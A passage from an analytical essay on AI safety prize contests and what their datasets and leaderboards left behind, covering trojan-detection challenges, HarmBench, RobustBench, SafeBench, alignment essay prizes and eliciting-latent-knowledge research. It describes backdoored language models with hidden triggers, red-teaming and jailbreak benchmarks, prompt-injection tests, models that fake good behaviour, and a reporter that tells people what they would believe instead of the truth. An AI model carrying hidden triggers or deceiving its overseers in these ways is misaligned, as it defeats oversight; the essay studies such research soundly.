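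The challenge did use methods that TrojAI had paid for. A team called PurdueRutgers came second in both the target-label and trigger-synthesis tracks, partly using K-Arm, a trigger-search method whose paper is on TrojAI's publication list. Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers had been one of TrojAI's strongest teams, so this was probably much the same group. TrojAI's final report also lists Di Tang, who won the evasive track and shared first place in the final round, as a contractor at Indiana University Bloomington, along with Zihao Wang, another co-author of the challenge paper. The contest's results therefore came partly from continuing funding, which had kept these people working on trojans before the prize existed.

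Newcomers also did well. The Exness team, which shares its name with an online trading company, won the detection track with a method simpler than most published ones. The team calculated a few summary statistics for each layer of a network and trained a basic predictor on them. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked. As with the winner of HiggsML, the result doesn't show whether the team stayed in the field.

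Contests also helped paid researchers. For one study in the final report, TrojAI's evaluators used a poisoned language model that a separate 2024 competition had hosted, and compared its attention patterns with and without the trigger. They already had funding and a research question, and using the contest's model saved them from making their own.

### The 2023 edition and HarmBench

In 2023 the organisers replaced their own image networks with a large language model. According to CodaLab, the model in the new trojan track contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings that the model would produce when triggered. Entrants received the target strings and 200 example trojans, and had to work out the remaining triggers. The one 2022 track that entrants hadn't come close to solving also involved recovering triggers, so the organisers seem to have kept that problem but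 tested it on a different kind of model. CodaLab (2023) gives a development phase from 26 July and a test phase from 1 November. Entrants could make five submissions a day in the first phase and only five in total in the second, which limited how much they could learn from the hidden answers. The top three teams received money.

The 2023 edition also had a track on red teaming, or searching for inputs that make a model behave in ways its developers have tried to prevent. In CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the organisers explain that a classifier, a program that judges whether the model has shown a given behaviour, would score the entries first. People would then score the top ten teams by hand to decide the final order. The track therefore mixed the two kinds of contest.

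In early 2024, Mazeika, Hendrycks and other members of the group released HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing automated red-teaming methods and measuring how well models refuse harmful requests. The 2023 track looks like its forerunner. Both use a set of unwanted behaviours and a classifier that decides whether a model has shown them, and anyone can run that classifier without involving the judges.

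HarmBench is the clearest case here of a contest turning into a lasting benchmark, and it is consistent with two explanations. One is that the contest left a task that others could repeat. The other is that the organisers were determined to continue. They were the first to repeat the task, and they moved from image trojans to language-model trojans and red teaming as the field's interests changed. Essay contests with equally determined organisers might also have produced a successor. The 2022 networks played no visible part in HarmBench.

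### What the cost estimate counts

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, has estimated what the 2022 challenge achieved for its cost. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is roughly a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of models' resistance to inputs designed to fool them. The model works out the following for each entrant, with the contest and without it:

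QARYs = job weight × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years from the contest, and the benefit is the difference between the two results, added up over all entrants.

The estimate of the benefit changes a great deal as the builders add each part:

| What the estimate includes | Benefit (QARYs) |
|---|---|
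| Number of entrants, with a fixed gain for each | 120 |
| Weights for different jobs | 45 |
| Relevance of the research | 360 |
| Productivity, leaving the field, and a time discount | 26 |

The first line is based on a gain of 0.6 QARYs per entrant, which implies about 200 entrants. The job weights then reduce the total because many entrants were engineers. An engineer or a doctoral student counts as 0.1 of a scientist, and a professor counts as 10 (a student's expected weight rises to about 0.67 after graduation).

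The builders give trojan research a relevance weight of 10, compared with 1 for adversarial robustness. They assume that scientists, professors and students in the contest already had a 50 per cent chance of working on trojans, and otherwise worked on something with a weight of 0.1. The average relevance before the contest is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. The builders assume that 2 per cent of these participants' research then moves to trojans, which raises the average to 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.15. Half of that 2 per cent was already on trojans, so only about 1 per cent of their work changes topic. The builders assume no change for engineers.

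The last step divides the total by about 14, mostly because the builders value research 20 per cent less for each year it is delayed. This leaves 26 QARYs for about $65,000, or 390 per million dollars. By the same method, paying a very able scientist to study trojans for a year costs $500,000 and yields 84 QARYs, or 170 per million. The contest looks better because it cost about $300 per entrant.

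The 2 per cent is a guess. The builders asked practitioners how the contest might have influenced entrants, and they say this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number. They recommend comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group, which would also help separate a contest's effect from growth in the field.

The formula counts only what entrants do, not what anyone else does with the released networks or the starter kit. A student who downloaded the networks in 2024 and wrote a thesis on them would add nothing. Reuse by entrants counts only indirectly, through the 2 per cent. The $65,000 in costs also includes nothing for keeping a ranking open. Awards take $50,000, fixed costs take $12,000, and the small remainder covers labour that grows with the number of entrants.

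The estimate therefore can't help decide between contests with artifacts and contests without them. An essay contest on trojans with the same entrants, the same budget and the same assumed 2 per cent would also come out at 26 QARYs. The choice of topic does change the result. The builders compare the challenge with an imaginary $50,000 prize for research on making AI systems averse to seeking power, a topic they rate as ten times as relevant as trojans. That prize scores 9,900 QARYs per million dollars, about 25 times as many as the challenge.

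The formula counts the very able scientist in the comparison as ten average ones, so a year of trojan research by an average scientist is worth about 8.4 QARYs if the alternative was irrelevant work. Three such years of research caused by the data would add about 25 QARYs, nearly doubling the contest's estimated benefit. If they began two years after the contest, the discount would reduce that to about 16. A scientist who would have studied trojans anyway, and used the networks to avoid training new ones, would add only the months saved.

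## Other safety competitions that left data or a ranking

The trojan contests left trained models and, in TrojAI's case, a ranking. Four other efforts in AI safety left datasets with no ranking, a ranking whose entries only people could score, a ranking that never had a prize, and benchmarks submitted as contest entries.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve as they get larger and train on more text. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for exceptions. Its organisers suspected that learning to predict human text also teaches models habits that hurt them on other tasks, and that greater size could strengthen those habits. Entrants had to submit test questions on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, an argument for why the failure mattered, and a plot of results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

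One winning task asked a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a small mistake in it. Small models usually managed this, but larger ones tended to correct the mistake. Most winning tasks offered a fixed set of answers, and the organisers scored them by classification loss:

loss = average over questions of −log [ P(correct answer) / total P of all the answers offered ]

P is the probability the model gives to an answer. A task showed inverse scaling if this loss rose with the computing power used to train the model.

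To guard against false results, the organisers ran every entry on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which served as a held-out test because entrants couldn't have tuned their questions to them. Crowd workers also answered at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the entrants' answers 98 to 100 per cent of the time. This check was necessary because anyone could fake inverse scaling by swapping the answers to easy true-or-false questions.

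The $250,000 prize fund allowed for ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. The contest drew 50 entries in its first round and 49 in its second, which could include improved versions of first-round entries. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, worth $55,000 at the advertised rate. They awarded no second or grand prizes because no task met the criteria for them.

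They then released the 11 winning datasets under a licence that allows any reuse with credit. The datasets contain 37,524 questions, more than half from a single task on rounding to significant figures. There was no leaderboard, and it is hard to see what one would have ranked, since entrants had competed to find failures and anyone who came later with a better model would be removing them.

Soon after the contest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported tests of the Inverse Scaling Prize's 11 winning tasks on larger models. On six of them, performance fell with size at first and then recovered. When the prompt included one solved example, all the tasks showed either this U shape or a flat line. This follow-on work used the contest's data to check its claim that larger models do worse on these tasks, and it weakened that claim. McKenzie and colleagues accept the result and say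 their tasks helped bring it about.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the prize's question from the computing power used to train a model to the power the model uses while answering. The paper cites the prize datasets as background and motivation, but its experiments use newly written tasks, so a count of papers that use the prize data would probably miss it.

This is what we would expect from the worked example. An entry needed only 300 questions, so a researcher with a new idea about inverse scaling could write a test in a few weeks and had little reason to adopt an old one. The idea and its name survived, but an essay could also have passed those on. The idea was not new in 2022 either. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work that had found larger models repeating more falsehoods, so the contest collected examples of an effect that researchers had already begun to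 study.

### MineRL BASALT: a ranking that needs people

BASALT was a contest in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building. Entrants had to train an agent, a program that plays the game by itself, on tasks whose goals are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. One criterion in the later evaluation was whether the agent had found a cave, and another was whether it had matched a style, which no simple program can check.

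*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers' proposal, contrasts the contest with its sister competition, MineRL Diamond. In Diamond, the game shows whether an agent has succeeded, and entrants had to work with a fixed set of recorded human play and limited computation. BASALT entrants could use any kind of feedback that contractors who knew Minecraft could give after at most 30 minutes of extra instruction. The organisers thought BASALT was the first contest to test learning from human feedback on tasks that require a sequence of decisions.

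The proposal also contains a small piece of evidence that the dataset Diamond released influenced which methods people tried, at least while the contest lasted. Many Diamond entrants used imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy recorded behaviour, and the BASALT organisers attribute this to the recordings in the dataset.

BASALT ran with the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 2022. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists co-authors from several universities and a US Army laboratory, and five who give their affiliation as independent. Some of these five were probably entrants, which would mean that the contest led at least a few people without a research post to co-author a paper. The 2022 contest followed the field's shift to fine-tuning foundation models, which are large models that developers train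 on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the retrospective on the 2022 edition, explains that people judged the agents and that the organisers turned the judgments into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. TrueSkill treats each agent's skill as uncertain, with a best estimate μ and a spread σ. The chance that a judge prefers agent A to agent B is

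P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where β is the luck in a single performance and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Each judgment moves the two estimates and narrows their spreads.

This works well for a contest that ends on a fixed date, but it makes a standing leaderboard expensive. A new agent's score starts with a wide spread, and only more judging can narrow it. Suppose judges prefer one agent to another 60 per cent of the time. Telling that apart from a coin toss takes about 100 judgments, which give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 points, half the 10-point lead. If a judge needs ten minutes to watch both recordings, comparing the two agents on one task takes about 17 hours of paid work. A program can score the same comparison for the price of the electricity.

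Besides the money, it is difficult to compare scores across years, because a rating has meaning only relative to the agents and judges that produced it. Scores from 2022 and 2025 are comparable only if the new judges also watch some of the old agents, so somebody has to keep recordings of those agents or keep them running. Entrants also can't have their agents judged every hour, so they lose the fast feedback that Liberman credits with winning over the speech researchers.

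The organisers later released *BEDD* (2023) to address some of these problems. It combines recorded demonstrations for training agents with human judgments of play on the BASALT tasks, broken down by criteria such as finding the cave and matching the style. Newcomers can compare their agents with earlier ones without rerunning the contest. But the recommended way to evaluate a new agent still involves human judgment, so they need people to judge their own agents, though not the old ones. They could train a program to imitate the stored judgments, but the ranking would then reward agents for scoring well with the program rather than with people.

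*BEDD* also discusses MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark that other researchers released while the BASALT contests were under way. MineDojo came with a large collection of gameplay and scores each attempt only as success or failure. That scoring makes it easier to run for years, but it can't measure what BASALT set out to measure. BASALT's organisers chose the harder question, and as a result their ranking stops when the judging ends.

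### Adversarial robustness: contests and a ranking with no prize

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, such as a photo of a cat that a classifier labels as a truck after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2017 Google Brain organised a contest on adversarial examples at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Some teams submitted programs that altered images, others submitted classifiers built to resist them, and the organisers ran the two groups against each other. A team's score therefore depended on who else had entered, and an outsider who wanted to know how a new defence would have done needed everyone else's programs.

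In 2018 researchers at Google and elsewhere proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which would have let attackers use any image that a person could label without doubt. They planned a warm-up and then a stage with prize money. It isn't clear whether the prize stage was ever held.

RobustBench has never offered a prize, so it comes close to a direct test of whether a leaderboard can keep people working without a contest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2020) set it up because papers often overstated the robustness of their defences by testing them with weak attacks. RobustBench scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some using the model's internals and others only its outputs. Croce and colleagues cite a large study in which AutoAttack measured robustness more accurately than the original paper did for nearly every defence.

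The main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack.

RobustBench accepts a model only if it meets three conditions:

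- Its gradients are not generally zero. (A gradient shows how the output changes when the input changes, and most attacks follow it.)
- It contains no randomness when it makes a prediction.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while making a prediction.

The maintainers set these limits because defences outside them often make the usual attacks harder to carry out without making the model much more robust.

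Each entry requires little work from the maintainers. According to the project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *robustbench*, entrants run the released scoring code on their own computers, post the results in a form on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and submit the model, either as a public download or privately. The test images are public, which would be a serious weakness on most leaderboards, but here the attack makes a new test for each model, and anyone can repeat it on the public models.

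A defence could still resist AutoAttack but fail against other attacks. RobustBench therefore accepts outside evaluations that use attacks designed for one defence, and it records the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse, a 2024 entry, as 75.28 per cent, the best in the main ranking. RobustBench's own table has the same model at 73.10 per cent, second to another 2024 entry at 73.71. MeanSparse's score is probably lower there because someone devised a stronger attack and someone else entered the result.

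Old copies of the ranking and of the project's list of downloadable models show how it grew. The full ranking is somewhat longer than the list, so rows below that come from one can't be fairly compared with rows that come from the other.

| Newest entries in the copy | What it lists | Defended models, main CIFAR-10 test | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Full ranking | 45 | 65.87% |
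| February 2022 | Downloadable models | 53 | 66.56% |
| 2024 | Downloadable models | 75 | 73.71% |
| 2024, as counted in July 2026 | Full ranking | 98 | 75.28% (AutoAttack only) |

The first row comes from an early version of RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The second comes from *astorfi/robustbench*, Ecosyste.ms' entry for someone's copy of the code, and the last comes from Bunzel. The full ranking roughly doubled after 2020. Bunzel counts 186 models on the four rankings he studied, and the newest of them dates from 2024.

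The leaderboard drew new entries for about four years with no prize, longer than either trojan challenge ran. However, as the selection effect would predict, the entrants were already writing papers on robustness, and the ranking mostly collected results they would have published anyway. The early website put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 2,000, and later versions put it at more than 3,000, so the 45 models in 2020 were a small selection from a large field.

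RobustBench clearly added a check on published defences. Four defences on its 2020 ranking had a robust accuracy below 2 per cent, and one of them had exactly zero, the same as a model with no defence. A researcher choosing a method to build on could avoid those four without testing them, which saves time even if it leads to no additional papers.

Entries seem to have dried up while there was still room to improve. The model with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy labels 93.68 per cent of ordinary images correctly, so attacks still lower its accuracy by about 20 points. In the worked example's terms, if each gain needs more computing power than the last, the chance of success can become too low to justify an entry well before scores are perfect. The highest entries of 2024 use very large networks of their type, and few university groups could train one just to try an idea. Researchers may also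 have moved to attacks on language models, as the trojan organisers did. The ranking's history fits both explanations.

When Ecosyste.ms last checked the leaderboard's code, nobody had changed it for 11 months. Ecosyste.ms credits 15 proposed changes to named contributors. Eight came from the account that also hosts AutoAttack, evidently Francesco Croce's, and at least two others appear to have come from entry authors. Although several universities share the leaderboard, it seems to depend heavily on one person, who started it as a researcher and has had no contest budget to pay for it.

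People still use the software and the ranking. Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,086 downloads of the software in a month, though automatic installations probably inflate that figure. Bunzel's paper is firmer evidence of continued use. He used the ranking as a dataset to measure how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy, and found that the models on the main ranking average 12 points below the best undefended model and about 7.6 points below an undefended network of the same or a similar design. He could do this two years after the newest entry because the old scores, all measured in the same way, were still online.

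### SafeBench: paying for benchmarks

After two contests on trojans, the Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, which asked entrants to build a benchmark instead of beating one. It opened on 25 March 2024 and closed on 25 February 2025, with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, for three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. By default, every entry's code and data had to be public on GitHub, but the Center reserved the right to hold back datasets that dealt with dangerous abilities.

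Because a panel of judges chose the winners, SafeBench was an idea contest in form, even though each entry was an artifact. The judges looked at how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easy it was to score. The contest drew nearly 100 entries, about as many as the Inverse Scaling Prize, which also collected tests but paid far less for each. The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of its newsletter, lists the winners of April 2025:

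| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking ability, on 40 professional-level security puzzles |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether hostile text can hijack an AI agent that uses tools: 97 tasks and over 600 security cases |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Backdoor attacks on language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
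| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat text models also work on models that read images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Spotting models that fake good behaviour, from their internals: 324 pairs of models |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation: over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding errors in biology laboratory protocols |

BackdoorLLM extends the subject of the trojan contests to language models. Poser resembles TrojAI in another way, because it provides hundreds of trained models, half of them deceptive, so that other researchers don't have to train their own. If the worked example is right, Poser should attract more outside research than a list of questions would, because it saves its users more work.

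Cybench has the best record of outside use. According to the newsletter, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic all used it to evaluate advanced models. This matters more than a citation because they ran the test on systems that people were about to use. The newsletter lists no outside users for the other seven winners, but it came out as the prizes were announced, when several of the benchmarks were less than a year old.

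The timing also limits how much credit the prize deserves. Those three organisations had used Cybench before it won. The rules allowed only benchmarks released after the launch, but these included ones whose authors had already written a paper. AgentDojo was one of these. Its developer, Invariant Labs, writes in *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) that it had released the benchmark with ETH Zurich the year before. The prize may have encouraged some teams to build or finish a benchmark, but for the two best-known winners it looks more like the kind of payment for proven work that the 2026 forum post recommends.

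The announced conditions covered release but not maintenance. Each winning team was therefore responsible for its own benchmark, whose survival probably depends more on the team's institution than on the prize. Cybench came from two research centres at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, with a law student leading a team of computer science students under three professors. The centres remain after the students graduate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench*, from another group at the university, has a table showing how eight models did on each of the 40 puzzles. The table preserves the results for later study without anyone having to score new models, as the HiggsML archive preserves its collision data.

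A benchmark of 40 puzzles also becomes too easy as models improve, and a single payment at the end of a contest doesn't fund new ones. The $250,000 in prizes for eight benchmarks averages about $31,000 each, less than the 70,000 euros the L2RPN organisers spent on data alone. The prizes therefore can't have covered the full cost of building the larger benchmarks, and they left nothing for later years.

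| Case | Artifact | Upkeep | Lasting use on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | 11 datasets, no ranking | Almost none needed | Direct reuse in 2022; by 2025, background for a paper that wrote its own tasks |
| MineRL BASALT (2021 and 2022) | Human-judged rankings, then a dataset of demonstrations and judgments | New judges for each new agent | The organisers' own dataset of 2023 |
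| RobustBench (from 2020, no prize) | Standing leaderboard and downloadable models | Volunteers, chiefly one; entrants run the scoring | 98 models on the main ranking, none newer than 2024; a new analysis of the scores in 2026 |
| SafeBench (2024–25) | Eight benchmarks, built by the entrants | Left to each winning team | Cybench in use at two government institutes and Anthropic, before it won |

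## Contests for essays and proposals

Between 2017 and 2023, AI safety funders also paid for at least four contests for essays and proposals, most of which could not be scored automatically. Any follow-on work has to develop an entry's arguments further, so it is harder to find than a new leaderboard entry.

### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new work on AI alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, supplied the money. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) set no particular question or length limit. Entries had to contain novel ideas about alignment and first appear online during the contest.

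The first round drew more than 40 entries in two months, and the organisers tripled the prize money. *Announcement* (cousin_it, 2018) named six winners; cousin_it is Slepnev's username on LessWrong, the forum where much of the contest took place. The second round had 37 entries and five winners (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and the third had 12 participants and two winners (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018, in a later post). The fourth had 10 entries and four winners, and the post naming them, also titled *Announcement* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019), announced the end of the prize.

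| Round | Open | Entries | Prizes | Paid out | Entries per month | Average payout per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov – 31 Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | 21 | $375 |
| 2 | 15 Jan – 1 Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | 15 | $405 |
| 3 | 15 Apr – 30 Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | 5 | $833 |
| 4 | 15 Jul – 31 Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | 2 | $2,000 |

LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. Those amounts match the announcements, so $60,000 is almost certainly right.

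The fall in entries was probably less steep than it looks in the table. Some people submitted several posts in the early rounds, the figure in the third announcement is the number of participants, and the fourth round allowed one entry each. But the organisers still got fewer entries in the last round, even though they had made it more than twice as long because they suspected that two and a half months was too short.

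The average payout per entry rose more than fivefold, but people still stopped entering. One reader argued at the time that the number of entries ought to level off, because fewer entries give each entrant a better chance. An organiser, evidently Slepnev, replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but prestige falls when entries fall. Another commenter suggested that some 30 people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write.

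The official reason for stopping was that participation had slowed from round to round. In the comments, the organisers added that the prize was small "in terms of both money and prestige", that it mainly took up time, and that they had no good ideas for making it grow. LessWrong's summary interprets this as the organisers' time, which is probably right, though the comment doesn't specify. Slepnev's own main reason was that it wasn't fun to work on a project without growth, even for an important cause. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons he had learned. Readers reminded him more than once, and one later looked for the write-up, couldn't find it, and asked whether it had been published.

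All this happened while prize money was still available, so the lack of an artifact can't have ended the contest, though it could have affected what came afterwards.

### Work that came out of the prize

Two winners credited the prize with getting their entries written. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), won the first round with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on the ways that optimising a stand-in for a goal can go wrong. He commented that the post had been 20 per cent written in his drafts for months, that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it had started him writing publicly. Vanessa Kosoy won the third round with an essay setting out a research agenda. She usually avoided publishing anything without a substantial theorem in it. According to a comment that is evidently hers, she would probably not have written the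 essay without the prize, or would have written it much later.

Both pieces led to more work. David Manheim worked with Garrabrant to formalise some of the taxonomy in a paper, entered it in the second round, and said he was working on another about cases that involve an adversary. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* later offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's agenda by October 2023, with a possible research job at ALTER, an organisation working on the agenda. The essay had been out for five years by then and had no dataset attached. But a funder was paying for more work on the topic, so the prize is as consistent with continued funding keeping research going as with a good essay doing so.

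However, several readers complained that the prize mostly paid people for what they would have done anyway. The first prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper that was already under way. One commenter on the last round looked through the winners and found none who both had a full-time job unrelated to alignment and lacked the financial support to concentrate on the work. Alexander Turner, who won twice, was a partial exception. He replied that he had developed his first entry in his spare time, at perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week, while researching molecule design and finishing his coursework.

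Garrabrant and Kosoy each won money in three of the four rounds, and Turner in two, so the three had a share in 8 of the 17 prizes. A commenter who was evidently Christiano defended these awards. He wanted a world that consistently funds good alignment work, and he thought that if prizes went only to work that wouldn't otherwise exist, every winner would have to make up a story about why it wouldn't. That is a reasonable way to run a prize, but it makes the prize a poor test of whether prizes cause research. The complaints seem to have persuaded Slepnev, who concluded that beginners need gradual rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, and that a contest was probably the wrong format.

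### The AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had paid for the 2022 trojan prizes, ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest replaced a similar one that the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had announced in 2022 and dropped when FTX collapsed. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners. Two received $50,000 each, two $37,500 and two $25,000. The total of $225,000 was almost four times what the AI Alignment Prize paid out.

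When a reader asked how much the entries had changed views at Open Philanthropy, Jason Schukraft, who had announced the results, replied that staff opinions varied. He said that even for the staff who served as judges, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the contest had asked for challenges to the funder's position. The judges said that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners, and that they had rewarded some essays for clear arguments even though they rejected the conclusions.

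Mowshowitz, by then a reader rather than an organiser, predicted that the effort would be wasted. Because of those caveats, nobody outside the panel could tell which arguments the judges had found useful, which had only sharpened a disagreement, and which they had dismissed.

The argument over one of the top essays shows the difficulty. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow had argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Rates weren't higher, so they concluded that either the markets were badly wrong or such AI wasn't close. Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal months before and was puzzled that the judges still rated the essay so highly. Another reader thought "refuted" was too strong, because investors have a lot of money at stake in being right. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the central prediction might have the wrong sign,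 since excitement about AI could make people more eager to invest and push rates down. There was no agreed way to settle which reply was correct, so later readers would have to judge the whole exchange for themselves.

Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a tournament in which people forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another. It called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. The tournament had run in 2022 without Open Philanthropy's money, but in December of that year the funder recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years, 28 times the contest's prize money, for the institute's later research. The work that most impressed the judges therefore had an institution and a budget behind it. Among the contest's winners, there is one small sign of continuation in Michael Cohen's updated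 version of his entry on the safety of imitation learning, which he wrote with Marcus Hutter.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano had meanwhile started the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which in early 2022 consisted of him and Mark Xu. Its research focused on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer a straightforward question honestly when the model has learned the answer but people can't check it.

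ARC's standard case is a model that predicts what a camera will show next. Suppose somebody tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The model may have detected this. One way to question it is to train a second component, a reporter, on cases where people know the right answers. ARC hoped the reporter would become a "direct translator", which puts the model's knowledge into human terms. It could equally become a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers on all the training cases and differ only when the person is fooled, which is when honest answers matter.

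The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for training strategies that favour the direct translator, and its rule for winning was unusually exact for an idea contest. ARC published a list of counterexamples, situations in which every strategy so far would fail, and a proposal earned $5,000 if ARC had to invent a new counterexample to defeat it. A proposal could earn $50,000 if ARC hadn't considered it and it was either promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Later proposals also had to survive any counterexamples ARC added to the list.

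*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reported that 25 people had submitted 30 proposals by mid-January and that ARC had awarded $70,000 to eight of the proposals. ARC reported a final total of 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

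ARC's growing list of counterexamples worked partly like a benchmark. Entrants could check an idea against it before submitting, and it became harder to pass as people got better at the problem. But a person had to do the checking, and ARC said it didn't plan to spend time evaluating anything that arrived after 15 February, though people with a promising idea could still email. The list stayed online after that, as the HiggsML data did, with nobody responsible for scoring.

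### Experiments before and after the datasets

Experiments on this question began before anyone had built a shared test for it, which suggests that people didn't need one to start. In December 2022, ten months after the contest closed, Burns, Ye and colleagues tested a method for finding what a language model knows without using its answers or any labelled data. Their paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, cites ARC's report on the problem. They used ten existing datasets of ordinary tasks such as judging film reviews.

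Their method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one "no". It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to give each statement a probability of being true. For each question the probe tries to minimise

loss = [ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + [ the smaller of p(yes) and p(no) ]²

The first term penalises contradictions, since a statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

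The probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. To imitate a model that gives unreliable answers, the researchers put a list of wrongly answered questions before the real question. The list had little effect on most models, so the researchers could test the idea on only one. That model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's didn't fall.

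A year later, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) released a purpose-built test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. It includes 12 datasets and 96 models, one for each pairing of a dataset with one of eight base models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums is one too high. An experimenter can train a probe on Alice's easy questions, apply it to Bob's hard ones, and see whether its predictions match the truth or Bob's answers.

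They measured success by the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which had an average AUROC of 0.53. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap, or an AUROC of about 0.79.

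The datasets also allowed a comparison that the 2022 experiments couldn't provide, and it made the probe of Burns and colleagues look worse than the 2022 paper had. The probe recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions, but 15 per cent when Mallen and colleagues trained it without labels on all the examples, as its inventors had intended.

So the datasets improved the experiments but did not start them. Mallen and colleagues also describe a similar test, built by Roger and colleagues earlier in 2023, that trained models on imperfect stand-ins for an outcome. The order of events is evidence against the idea that researchers neglected the question because they lacked an artifact, although two tests within a year suggest that they felt the need for one.

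Later reuse of the quirky models is patchy. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a new model for *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, which gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Several techniques recovered the word, including some that use only the model's output. *MechELK* (2026) lists the quirky models among its benchmarks, so a count of papers using the dataset would include it. But it describes them as 1,200 factual questions with altered models, which doesn't match the 12 datasets, and its tests use Llama 3 models, a family that Mallen and colleagues hadn't altered.

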